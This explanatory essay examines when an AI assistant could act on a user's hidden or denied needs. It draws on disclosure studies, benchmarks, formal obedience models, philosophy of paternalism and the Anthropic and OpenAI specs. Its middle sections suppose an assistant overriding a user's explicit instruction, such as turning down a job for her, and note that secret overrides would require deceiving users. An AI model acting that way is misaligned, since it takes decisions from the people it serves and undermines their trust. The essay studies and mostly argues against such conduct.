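Someone who is ashamed may talk more freely if nobody is there to judge. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested this with a virtual interviewer, an animated woman on a screen who asked people about their health. They told some participants that the interviewer was fully automatic, and others that a person in another room was controlling it and could see and hear them. Those who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing things and less effort to make a good impression. A journal article by Lucas and colleagues from the same year adds that these participants showed sadness more intensely, and that observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

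According to USC, where the team worked, people were more honest about their symptoms when they thought no human was observing. That claim goes a little further than these measures, which show how guarded people felt and seemed, not whether their answers were true. The researchers also dropped 85 of their 239 recruits, apparently mostly for misidentifying who had controlled the interviewer. People who accept that no human is controlling a machine may be more open to begin with.

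A person operated the interviewer in some sessions, including some that participants thought were automatic. Whether a person was actually operating it made no difference to how guarded participants felt. A false belief in privacy therefore worked as well as a true one, which is a reason to worry that developers might make false claims about privacy to encourage disclosure.

Studies of current chatbots have produced conflicting results. In an experiment reported in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026), 373 people imagined a mental health consultation that ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. Their average willingness to disclose private information was 4.78 if they imagined a doctor in the room, 4.23 if they saw a text chat with a doctor, and 3.85 if they saw the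 same chat with a bot. They also felt no less inhibited with the bot.

The difference between the bot and the doctor on the screen was not statistically significant, so the screen may explain much of the gap. Many participants also seem not to have realised whether they were talking to a doctor or a bot. When asked on a seven-point scale whether they had chatted with a machine, the bot group averaged 5.92 and the group with the typing doctor averaged 5.12. Nobody had to disclose anything, so the experiment measured what people expect they would do.

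People who have actually used these systems often describe the opposite. In the field study *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), participants who kept a diary with a health program reported sharing more with it than they would with other people, mainly because they didn't feel judged. One participant told it things they wouldn't want to bother their friends with. Not wanting to bother others is a different obstacle from shame, and it might apply to Nadia, who may not want colleagues to worry about her. But people who already dislike confiding in software are less likely to join such a study or stay in it.

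*Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), a paper about conversational interfaces, brings together some of the conflicting results. In one study it cites, people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to an animated character or a human interviewer. In another, they were more willing to disclose things to an "algorithm" than to a person or an "AI assistant". People who believe that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans also disclose more to them. Giving an assistant a face and a name may therefore make people less willing to confide in it.

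### Warmth, and what it costs

A designer could instead try to make the assistant seem more human. Heidelberg University's *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human* (2026) describes two online studies in which people felt close to a chatbot mainly when they didn't know it was an AI. In emotional conversations they felt closer to it than to human partners. According to the University of Freiburg, which took part in the research, this was mainly because the AI revealed more personal information. People who knew beforehand that it was an AI felt less close to it and put less effort into their answers. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports a related but modest effect, and warns that misleading people could damage their trust.

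Both techniques rely on falsehood, because an AI has no childhood or bad week at work to confide and has to invent them. Tom might respond by talking about his manager, but he would have good reason to feel tricked if he found out, and he might say less to the next assistant.

A chatbot can show empathy without inventing a past, but its empathy can also lead people to say more than they meant to. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic, and most took no steps to protect their privacy. One had talked to a chatbot at length about their father's death. Another thought it was easy to give away medical history by accident, especially in a spoken conversation. A warm manner may therefore lead someone like Nadia to reveal her secret without making her any safer, and she could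 regret it the next day.

The people who disclose most may also be the most vulnerable. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that 60.8% of conversations with high self-disclosure involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. Using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being, especially among people who disclosed more. Unhappy people may seek out chatbots and tell them more, so this doesn't show that disclosure harmed them. Either way, developers shouldn't count disclosure as a success in itself.

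Flattery may also strengthen Ruth's belief in her own explanation. If an assistant tells her she is sensible to put her health first and cut out the drive, she may enjoy the conversation and talk at length about traffic. The students who talked to an agreeable AI mediator became more attached to their positions, and Ruth already has a motive to believe hers.

### Letting people hear their own reasons

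*Motivational interviewing* is a counselling method for people who are in two minds about changing something, such as smoking. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed it as an alternative to confronting people with their problem. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, list its four tasks. With Ruth, they might go like this:

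1. *Engaging.* The assistant listens and says back what it has understood: "You did that drive for six years, and this spring it became too much."
2. *Focusing.* They agree on what to talk about. It asks whether she would mind talking about what else changed in the spring.
3. *Evoking.* It asks what she would like about the senior job and what she would rather avoid. If she says that she doesn't want four people picking her apart, it repeats this and asks her to say more.
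4. *Planning.* Only when she begins to talk about what she might do does it bring up practical steps, such as coaching or a later date.

Counsellors also use a scale, so the assistant could ask Ruth how ready she feels to face the panel, from 0 to 10. If she says 3, it asks why she didn't say 0, and she will answer with a reason she feels at least partly ready. Asking why she didn't say 10 would get her to list her fears. The method is based on the assumption that people defend themselves against other people's arguments but take their own seriously. If the assistant told Ruth she was afraid of the panel, she would probably blame traffic jams instead.

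The self-signalling model suggests another reason this might help. In the simplest version of Ruth's example, she admits the fear only if λ, the weight she gives to bad news about herself, is below about 6.7. If the assistant mentions that plenty of capable people dread promotion panels, the admission is weaker evidence about her. That could lower λ from 8 to 6, and then she would accept the help.

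Motivational interviewing, however, steers people towards a particular change. A counsellor helping someone stop smoking tries to draw out *change talk*, the client's own statements in favour of changing, and to hear fewer statements against it. In Ruth's case, nobody has established whether she should want the promotion. If an assistant asked only about the attractions of the senior job, or only about its drawbacks, it might sway her decision, and she would feel that the reasons were her own. Asking equally about both sides is safer, although it may leave her undecided.

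The trial evidence for motivational interviewing is mixed. A 2019 Cochrane review by Nicola Lindson and colleagues, covering 37 trials with over 15,000 smokers, found too little evidence to say whether it helps people to stop, either compared with no treatment or when added to other support. A 2023 Cochrane review by Rosemarie Schwenker and colleagues, covering 93 trials on alcohol and drugs, found that it may reduce use for a while compared with no intervention, but seems to do little or no better than other active treatments. These trials mostly measured smoking, drinking and drug use, so they can't show whether people came to understand their own motives. For Ruth, the case for the method rests more on how it is supposed to work than on evidence that it cures self-deception.

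### Language models and users who would gladly tell

Several benchmarks test whether language models can find needs that a user hasn't stated. *AURA* contains 100 questions like "where is Lin Wei?", and another language model scores how well each answer covers the unspoken need, from 0 to 1. Literal answers averaged 0.22. A model that could look things up averaged 0.73, or 0.80 if it first considered what the user might really want. This extra step raised the score most, by 0.29, when the user wanted to know if somebody was free. It lowered the score by 0.09 on questions with a further hidden goal.

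The longer answers also contained more claims that the model hadn't checked, and human raters judged them less accurate. An assistant that guesses at needs can easily include the right one by mentioning many. The person asking isn't hiding anything in this test. The private facts are about Lin Wei, whose mood and availability the model can look up with a tool.

In *Implicit Intelligence*, the models couldn't ask the user a question, and even the best one failed more than half of the tasks. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so the low score is partly a result of how they chose the tasks.

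*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark in which an assistant has a limited number of questions to find up to three hidden preferences of a simulated user. Success ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the model, the topic and the number of preferences. Broad questions helped. For example, when a user who avoided spicy food wanted restaurants in Mumbai, GPT-4o-mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question, while Qwen2.5-7B first asked about regional dishes and festivals and reached the subject only in its fifth. Models also often learned a preference and then neglected it, which is a failure of memory or attention rather than of asking.

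The user in these tests answers truthfully once the assistant asks the right question. Tsaknakis and colleagues call this the worst case, because many real users volunteer little. When they let the simulated user comment on drafts, GPT-4o-mini's success at summarising patents rose from 64% to 100%. But this is the worst case only for users who are willing to tell the truth. Tom would give a false answer to a direct question about his manager, and these scores don't measure how an assistant would cope with that.

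The same is true of a more realistic test by Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcripts of 12 interviews in which staff at a cybersecurity company described their work, and had it suggest useful software that the staff hadn't asked for. From a team leader's account of performance reviews, for example, it inferred a need for software to transcribe and screen recorded calls, a task that took two hours per analyst each month. On average, two experts from the company rated 75% of the suggestions as likely to save time. So asking people how they spend their day can reveal needs they wouldn't think to list. But these employees had no obvious reason to disguise the tedious parts of their jobs, and the experts judged whether the ideas were useful, not whether the staff had already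 wanted them.

### Simulated clients who hold back

Researchers have begun to build simulated users that are harder to draw out. Zhu and colleagues based theirs on 83 profiles taken from real smokers' conversations with a counselling program. Each profile lists the smoker's background, motives for stopping, obstacles and possible next steps. An ordinary simulated client has the whole profile from the start and tends to give it away quickly. Their simulated client begins with only the background. It reveals at most one more item per turn, and only if the counsellor asks about it at a suitable stage. It refuses, or defends smoking, if the counsellor tries to persuade or confront it, and it ends the conversation if the counsellor keeps pressing for a commitment too early.

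They tried three AI counsellors on both kinds of client and recorded how often the client committed itself to a next step.

| Counsellor | Ordinary clients | Clients who hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Told to be confrontational | 89% | 0% |
| Told to use motivational interviewing | 94% | 23% |
| The same, with signals about the client's state | 100% | 99% |

Testing only on ordinary clients would have made confrontation look nearly as effective as listening. With clients who held back, the confrontational counsellor uncovered 38% of their obstacles to quitting but only 1% of their motives for it, so it mostly elicited arguments for smoking.

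This doesn't show that motivational interviewing works on people, because Zhu and colleagues wrote its principles into the client's rules. The counsellor that reached 99% also received some of the same signals that controlled the client, which no human counsellor gets. Even the new simulated clients stated facts that weren't in the visible part of their profile in 47% of their turns, compared with 7% for real smokers. An assistant trained on such clients might learn to draw out made-up facts.

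Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Compliance*) trained a simulated client to resist in more varied ways, such as becoming defensive, changing the subject or trying to take control. Their training data came from 1,849 Chinese counselling sessions. Because published sessions contain little resistance, they had a language model add resistance to most of them, and professional counsellors checked the labels. The resulting client reacted cooperatively 61% of the time, compared with 88% for an earlier simulator.

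Eight AI counsellors then talked to this client, among them GPT-5.1 and several models built for mental health. All of them often provoked resistance, at rates from 38% to 52%. Professional counsellors rated how much progress each one made after an episode of resistance, and none averaged more than 2.05 out of 3. Newer models may do better, but even a model that does well with willing users clearly still needs to improve with unwilling ones.

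Even these clients are more like Nadia and Tom than like Ruth. The program uses a profile of the client's real circumstances to produce its replies, so a skilful counsellor can learn the truth by overcoming the client's reluctance. To simulate Ruth, a designer would need to give her one set of motives that drives her behaviour and another that she sincerely reports. The test would also have to penalise an assistant that persuaded her she had a third set.

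## When an assistant may act on a need the principal denies

Even a well-judged question may get a denial. Suppose the nearby branch has offered Ruth the transfer, and accepting it would take her out of the promotion round. She tells the assistant to accept. It has noticed that the drive began to bother her in the month of her nomination, and it suspects that she really needs coaching and a later date for the panel. It could:

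- *comply*, and accept the transfer;
- *comply and mention the concern*, by accepting, telling her about the dates and reminding her that she has a week to change her mind;
- *ask* whether the panel has anything to do with it before accepting;
- *offer choices that fit several hypotheses*, for instance by letting her choose between accepting today and having the branch hold the job while she postpones the panel;
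- *act on the inferred need*, by turning the transfer down and booking the coaching and a later panel.

### How sure the assistant would have to be

Let q be the probability that Ruth has the hidden need. Complying is worth 10 to her if she doesn't have it and 2 if she does. Acting on the need is worth −10 if she doesn't have it, because she loses a job she wanted, and 10 if she does. Asking costs her 1 in delay and annoyance. Half of the people with the need admit it when asked, and the assistant then helps them. If she denies it, the assistant complies. On average, then:

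comply: 10 − 8q

ask: 9 − 4q

act: 20q − 10

Complying is best when q is below 0.25, asking is best from there to about 0.79, and acting is best above that.

From the dates in Ruth's calendar, the assistant estimates an 80% probability that she dreads the panel. That is just high enough to favor acting, which is worth 6.0, over asking, which is worth 5.8. If the probability were really 70%, acting would be worth 4 and asking 6.2. Overriding her therefore gains 0.2 over asking if the estimate is correct and loses 2.2 if it is ten percentage points too high.

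Her answer would also be evidence. Of 100 people like her, 80 have the need, and 40 of those admit it. The other 40 deny it, as do the 20 who don't have it, so a denial lowers the probability that she has the need from 80% to 40/60, or 67%. Acting on the need is better than complying only if that probability is above 71%, so the assistant should comply if she denies it. The assistant has a reason to ask only if her answer could change what it does.

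The two remaining options need a few more invented figures. Suppose mentioning the concern has a downside of 0.2, and a quarter of the people with the need then change their minds and get help. Suppose offering choices has a downside of 1, the same as asking, and three-quarters of the people with the need choose to have the job held, which is worth 8 to them. Everyone else accepts the transfer.

| Option | Without the need | With the need | Average if q is 0.8 |
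|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 10 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Comply and mention the concern | 9.8 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Ask | 9 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Offer choices | 9 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Act on the inferred need | −10 | 10 | 6.0 |

Offering choices is now the best option for Ruth, because people can choose the held job without admitting anything. With all five options available, the assistant should comply when q is below 0.1, mention its concern up to 0.32, offer choices up to about 0.81, and act only above that. However, the branch may refuse to hold the job.

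So far, overriding Ruth has been bad for her only if the assistant is wrong. She might also resent it when the assistant is right, and Nadia might find even a question intrusive. Going back to the three original options:

| | Comply below | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Being overridden costs 2 in itself | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Being overridden costs 5 in itself | 0.25 | Never |
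| A question costs 2 instead of 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If the penalty to her for being overridden is 5, asking is at least as good as acting, even when the assistant is certain. If the penalty for asking is more than about 2.9, the assistant should never ask and has to choose between complying and acting on a guess.

### The argument for acting

The case for overriding Ruth needs four premises:

1. What she asks for fails the interest behind it.
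2. The assistant can reliably tell what that interest is.
3. An assistant's job is to serve people's interests.
4. No stronger reason favours doing what she asked.

The transfer clearly fails Tom's interest, since he would keep his manager, but it serves Ruth's interest in avoiding the panel. It fails her only on a standard such as informed desire, and only if the panel would go well and she would like the senior job. Nadia has two interests, being near her father and keeping his illness private. An assistant that got her better terms by telling her employer about his illness would help her be near him but damage her interest in privacy.

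The 80% figure for the assistant's reliability is itself uncertain, because it depends on how many people dread panels and how often two dates coincide by chance, and a real assistant would have to estimate both. If an assistant makes rough estimates for thousands of people and acts on only the highest, it will also tend to pick people whose estimates are too high. It would rarely discover these errors, because someone who never took the branch job can't report how happy she would have been there.

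An assistant should serve the principal's interests and consider the purpose of a request, but it can use those interests to fill a gap in the request without replacing it. If Ruth had never said what to do about the panel, the assistant would have to work out what she wanted. Once she has considered the question and answered it, there is no gap to fill. Similarly, a lawyer may argue hard that a client should settle, but under the American Bar Association's model rules the client decides.

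The argument therefore depends mostly on whether some stronger reason favours doing what Ruth asked. Her choice might be better evidence of what she needs than the assistant's guess, she might have a right to decide even when she is wrong, and overriding her might make other people less candid.

### Obedience and deferral in formal models

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives an order in each round and can follow it or do something else. The robot and the person share a reward, which depends on the features of each action and on how much weight the person gives to each feature. Only the person knows these weights, θ. She sometimes gives a poor order, and the probability that she orders action a is proportional to

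exp(Q(a; θ)/β)

where Q is how good the action is for her and β is how erratic she is. As β approaches zero, she always gives the best order.

The best robot estimates what she wants (θ) from all her orders so far, then takes the action that estimate favours. Milli and colleagues prove that its expected result is never worse than that of a robot that follows every order, since following the order is always one of its choices. They also prove that it obeys every order if and only if she never makes a mistake. The more erratic she is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

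This argument for overriding people, that the robot "never expects to do worse", assumes that the robot's model of the person is right. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues gave some robots a model that left out features the person cared about. These robots disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still gained from their occasional disobedience.

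Tom's case shows how a missing feature could lead an assistant to override someone wrongly. Suppose the assistant's model of Tom includes pay and distance but not his manager. He has said that he minds the commute, but now he tells the assistant to refuse a well-paid job ten minutes from home. Under this model the refusal can only be a mistake, so the assistant accepts the job for him and overrides the most informative thing he did.

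Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to check whether its model is missing features. The robot obeys the first few orders, ten in their simulation. After each one, it finds the weights that best explain that order alone and checks whether they would have led it to choose the ordered action. If the model is sound, they nearly always would. If they often would not, the model is probably missing a feature, and the robot should keep obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience.

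Ruth's mistake also differs from the ones in the model, which are random and so tend to cancel out over many orders. She would choose the shorter drive every time, so a robot that learned from her in this way would become increasingly confident that she hates driving, and would obey her. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't make mistakes the way their model assumes.

Benavoli and colleagues reach a more favourable result for leaving decisions to people. In Proposition 1, they work out when the assistant in their signalling game should hand a decision back, in four cases:

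| | Assistant certain of her utility | Assistant uncertain of her utility |
|---|---|---|
| **She never chooses wrongly** | Handing back is as good as the best alternative | Handing back is always best |
| **She sometimes chooses wrongly** | Handing back is never best | It depends on how uncertain the assistant is and how often she errs |

To see how the last case works, suppose a new option has an 80% chance of being 4 points better for someone than what she has now, and a 20% chance of being 6 points worse. Carrying it out is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2 on average. If she always chose correctly, handing the decision back would be worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. If she chooses wrongly with probability e, it is worth 3.2 − 4.4e, so the assistant should hand it back as long as e is below about 27%. (In the paper's own model, errors are more common when the options are close in value.)

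An assistant that ignores its uncertainty loses this reason to consult anybody. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which an assistant learned from 30 noisy comparisons. When the assistant kept only its best estimate of the person's utility, it never handed the decision back. They also show that if messages are penalised, an assistant with no uncertainty never hands a decision back, even to someone who never errs. They advise people who value their supervisory role not to penalise messages.

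But handing back a decision helps only if the person's choice depends on what the assistant doesn't know. The earlier calculation about Tom's pay cut met this condition, and favoured letting him choose, because he knew how bad things were. Ruth, however, will choose the transfer whether the drive or the panel is behind her request, so handing the decision back to her is the same as complying. The formal case for deference is therefore weakest for self-deceived people, and defending Ruth's right to decide requires a different kind of reason.

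### Paternalism and the right to keep quiet

*Paternalism* is interfering with someone's choice against her will, for her own good. Philosophers usually distinguish *soft* from *hard* paternalism. A soft paternalist interferes only when the choice isn't really voluntary, for example because the person is misinformed or drunk, or for as long as it takes to find out whether the choice is voluntary. A hard paternalist will also overrule an informed and competent adult.

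The standard example of soft paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto a bridge that has been found unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought anyone could seize him and pull him back without infringing his liberty, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if harm is possible and not certain, Mill thought a person able to understand the risk should be warned and left to decide.

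Self-deception fits this distinction awkwardly. Like the man at the bridge, Ruth has a false belief, but hers is about her own motive. She knows what the branch job is and that accepting it ends her chance of promotion this year. A soft paternalist could reasonably tell her about the dates and ask her to wait a few days. If she hears this and still wants the transfer, she is much more like someone who crosses knowing the risk.

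The assistant might object that Ruth's motive keeps her from believing the explanation. That could be true, but if every denial counts as a symptom, nothing she could say would show that her choice was voluntary. Before it asks, the assistant should at least be able to name an answer that would change its mind. Of 100 people with Ruth's dates, 20 really do mind the drive. If the assistant dismissed their denials, it would tell all 20 that they didn't understand themselves, and they would lose the job they wanted.

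Hard paternalism has defenders too, and most people accept some of it, such as seatbelt laws. But a seatbelt law burdens each driver very little, and legislators pass it in public, for everyone, on the basis of accident statistics. An assistant that declines a job on Ruth's behalf imposes a large loss on her if it is wrong, and it relies on a private theory about her motives.

Tom's case raises a different problem. Finding him a job under another manager would hardly be paternalism, because it would give him what he wants despite what he says. But he fears exposure, and telling him "I can see that this is really about your manager" might drive him to defend his cover story. The assistant could instead include the distant job in his list.

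The philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay *Concealment and Exposure* (1998) helps explain why this might be better. Nagel argues that people can live together partly because they leave much of what they know about one another unacknowledged. In one of his examples, two academics meet at a party after one has published a harsh review of the other's book. They talk about property prices and travel, though both know about the review and neither is deceived. If one of them brought up the review, they would have to deal with it immediately, and probably couldn't have the conversation at all.

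On this view, an assistant that knows something about a person needs a separate justification for saying it. If an assistant has guessed that one of Nadia's relatives is ill, it can make sure her list includes jobs with flexible hours. It doesn't have to tell her its guess, and it shouldn't tell anyone else. She keeps control because she chooses from the list. This would stop being tactful if the assistant had searched her messages to find out, or if it denied having guessed when she asked.

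Nagel's argument is stronger for Nadia and Tom than for Ruth. They know what they are keeping back and can change their minds about it. Ruth can't decide to mention a fear she doesn't recognise, and if everyone around her tactfully avoids the subject, she may never recognise it. A friend who had noticed the dates and said nothing would have let her down. An obliging assistant could make this worse, because Ruth can now avoid the panel with a single sentence, where she might once have had to write to the branch herself and reconsidered while writing.

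This is a good argument against always complying in silence, but it supports speaking up much more strongly than it supports taking over. Ruth can ignore an unwanted remark about her calendar, which in the example leaves her 0.2 worse off. If the assistant wrongly turns down the job, she is 20 worse off, the difference between 10 and −10.

### How overriding teaches people to conceal

The thresholds don't account for changes in how candid people are. People who learn that an assistant overrides them will be more careful about what it can find out. Ruth might stop sharing her calendar, and Tom might rehearse his cover story more thoroughly. People with nothing to hide would also have reason to be more careful, because they could lose a job over an innocent coincidence.

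If the share of people who admit the need when asked falls from a half to a quarter, the value of asking changes from 9 − 4q to 9 − 6q.

| Share who admit the need | Asking is best | Acting is best |
|---|---|---|
| Half | From 0.25 to 0.79 | Above 0.79 |
| A quarter | From 0.50 to 0.73 | Above 0.73 |
| None | Never | Above 0.71 |

As people become less candid, the assistant learns less by asking them questions, so it has reason to override them on weaker evidence. That gives them more reason to conceal things, and the cycle repeats. An assistant that considers one case at a time may find every step sensible.

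The losses can easily exceed the gains. Overriding Ruth at 80% is worth 0.2 more than asking her. For someone with a 60% chance of a hidden need, the fall in candour reduces the value of asking from 6.6 to 5.4. If overriding Ruth made just one such person less candid, the loss of 1.2 would be six times Ruth's expected gain.

How far this happens depends on what people find out. Most users never learn how an assistant treated somebody else, so one secret override might not affect how open anyone is. But Ruth would soon discover that she had no job at the branch, and an assistant that kept its overrides secret would have to deceive the people it worked for. By publishing its rules, a developer can tell people in advance whether the assistant will override them. If the rules forbid overrides and the assistant follows those rules, people have some reason to be open.

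### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to do

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) are long documents describing how each company's models should behave. The OpenAI rules below come from the October 2025 version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update dealt mainly with teenagers, false or unsupported premises, and clarity about what a model can do.

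| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Underlying goals** | Attend to the motives behind a request, for example by pointing out other bugs without necessarily fixing them | Consider the intent behind the wording, but never pursue goals that the instructions don't state or logically require |
| **Unclear requests** | Ask if there is real ambiguity, and don't assume too much about what users "really" want | Make a safe guess, state assumptions, and ask where appropriate |
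| **Autonomy** | Voice concerns, then respect the user's decisions about their own life | Push back politely, then respect the user's final decision |
| **Wellbeing** | Give weight to long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic or dishonest | Raise a conflict with the user's best interests, as reasonably inferred from context |

Under either set of rules, the assistant could tell Ruth about the dates and ask about the panel. It should accept the transfer if she still wanted it. Amanda Askell, a lead author on Anthropic's document, described the attitude behind it in Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026): "We like people looking out for us without being paternalistic."

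The companies differ more in how firmly they rule out acting on an inferred need. OpenAI requires a model to stay within a scope of action agreed with the user, even if a step outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. If a wider scope would help, the model has to ask for it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user is having trouble with a peer. The model may suggest ways to approach the peer, but it must never message the peer by itself. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* justifies this structure partly by the value of human autonomy. The company wants its models to follow a chain of instructions rather than pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative.

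Anthropic relies more on judgement. Askell and colleagues say that fixed rules make most sense when errors are very costly, when a model's judgement may not be robust, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Acting on a need the principal denies seems to meet at least the first two conditions, so Anthropic's own reasoning offers a good case for a firm rule here. Users could also rely on a firm rule more easily when deciding how much to reveal.

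OpenAI also tells its models to prefer actions that are easy to reverse. A model asked to delete old promotional emails might offer to archive them instead. If Ruth could recover the branch job after a wrong refusal, making the mistake worth −2 to her instead of −10, the threshold for acting would fall from 0.79 to 0.69. That is a reason to look for reversible options, though refusing a job on her behalf would still go beyond what she had agreed to.

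Both companies treat some users and some dangers differently from others. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes how the company trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, and sends cases for human review when a user seems to be planning to harm others. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate rules for users aged 13 to 17. The model should encourage them to involve a parent or another trusted adult when there is a credible risk. These policies fit the usual limits on a right to decide for oneself, which is weaker for children and doesn't extend to harming other people. Neither limit applies to Ruth, who is an adult choosing between two jobs.

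In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested whether OpenAI models follow the company's rules, using 596 short conversations that covered 225 points in those rules. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers, including its own, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. They also left out tasks in which a model takes actions in the world, so the figures can't show how often an assistant would turn down a job its user had told it to accept.

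Other evidence from 2026 is indirect. In the lottery experiment, models often put people's past choices ahead of their written instructions when the two conflicted, though nobody there had denied a need. Most of the agents in the company chat misled colleagues to protect an employee's private wishes. Models can also fail by missing a need that matters. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to users in a mental health crisis, and called for better crisis detection and for responses that take more account of the user's situation.
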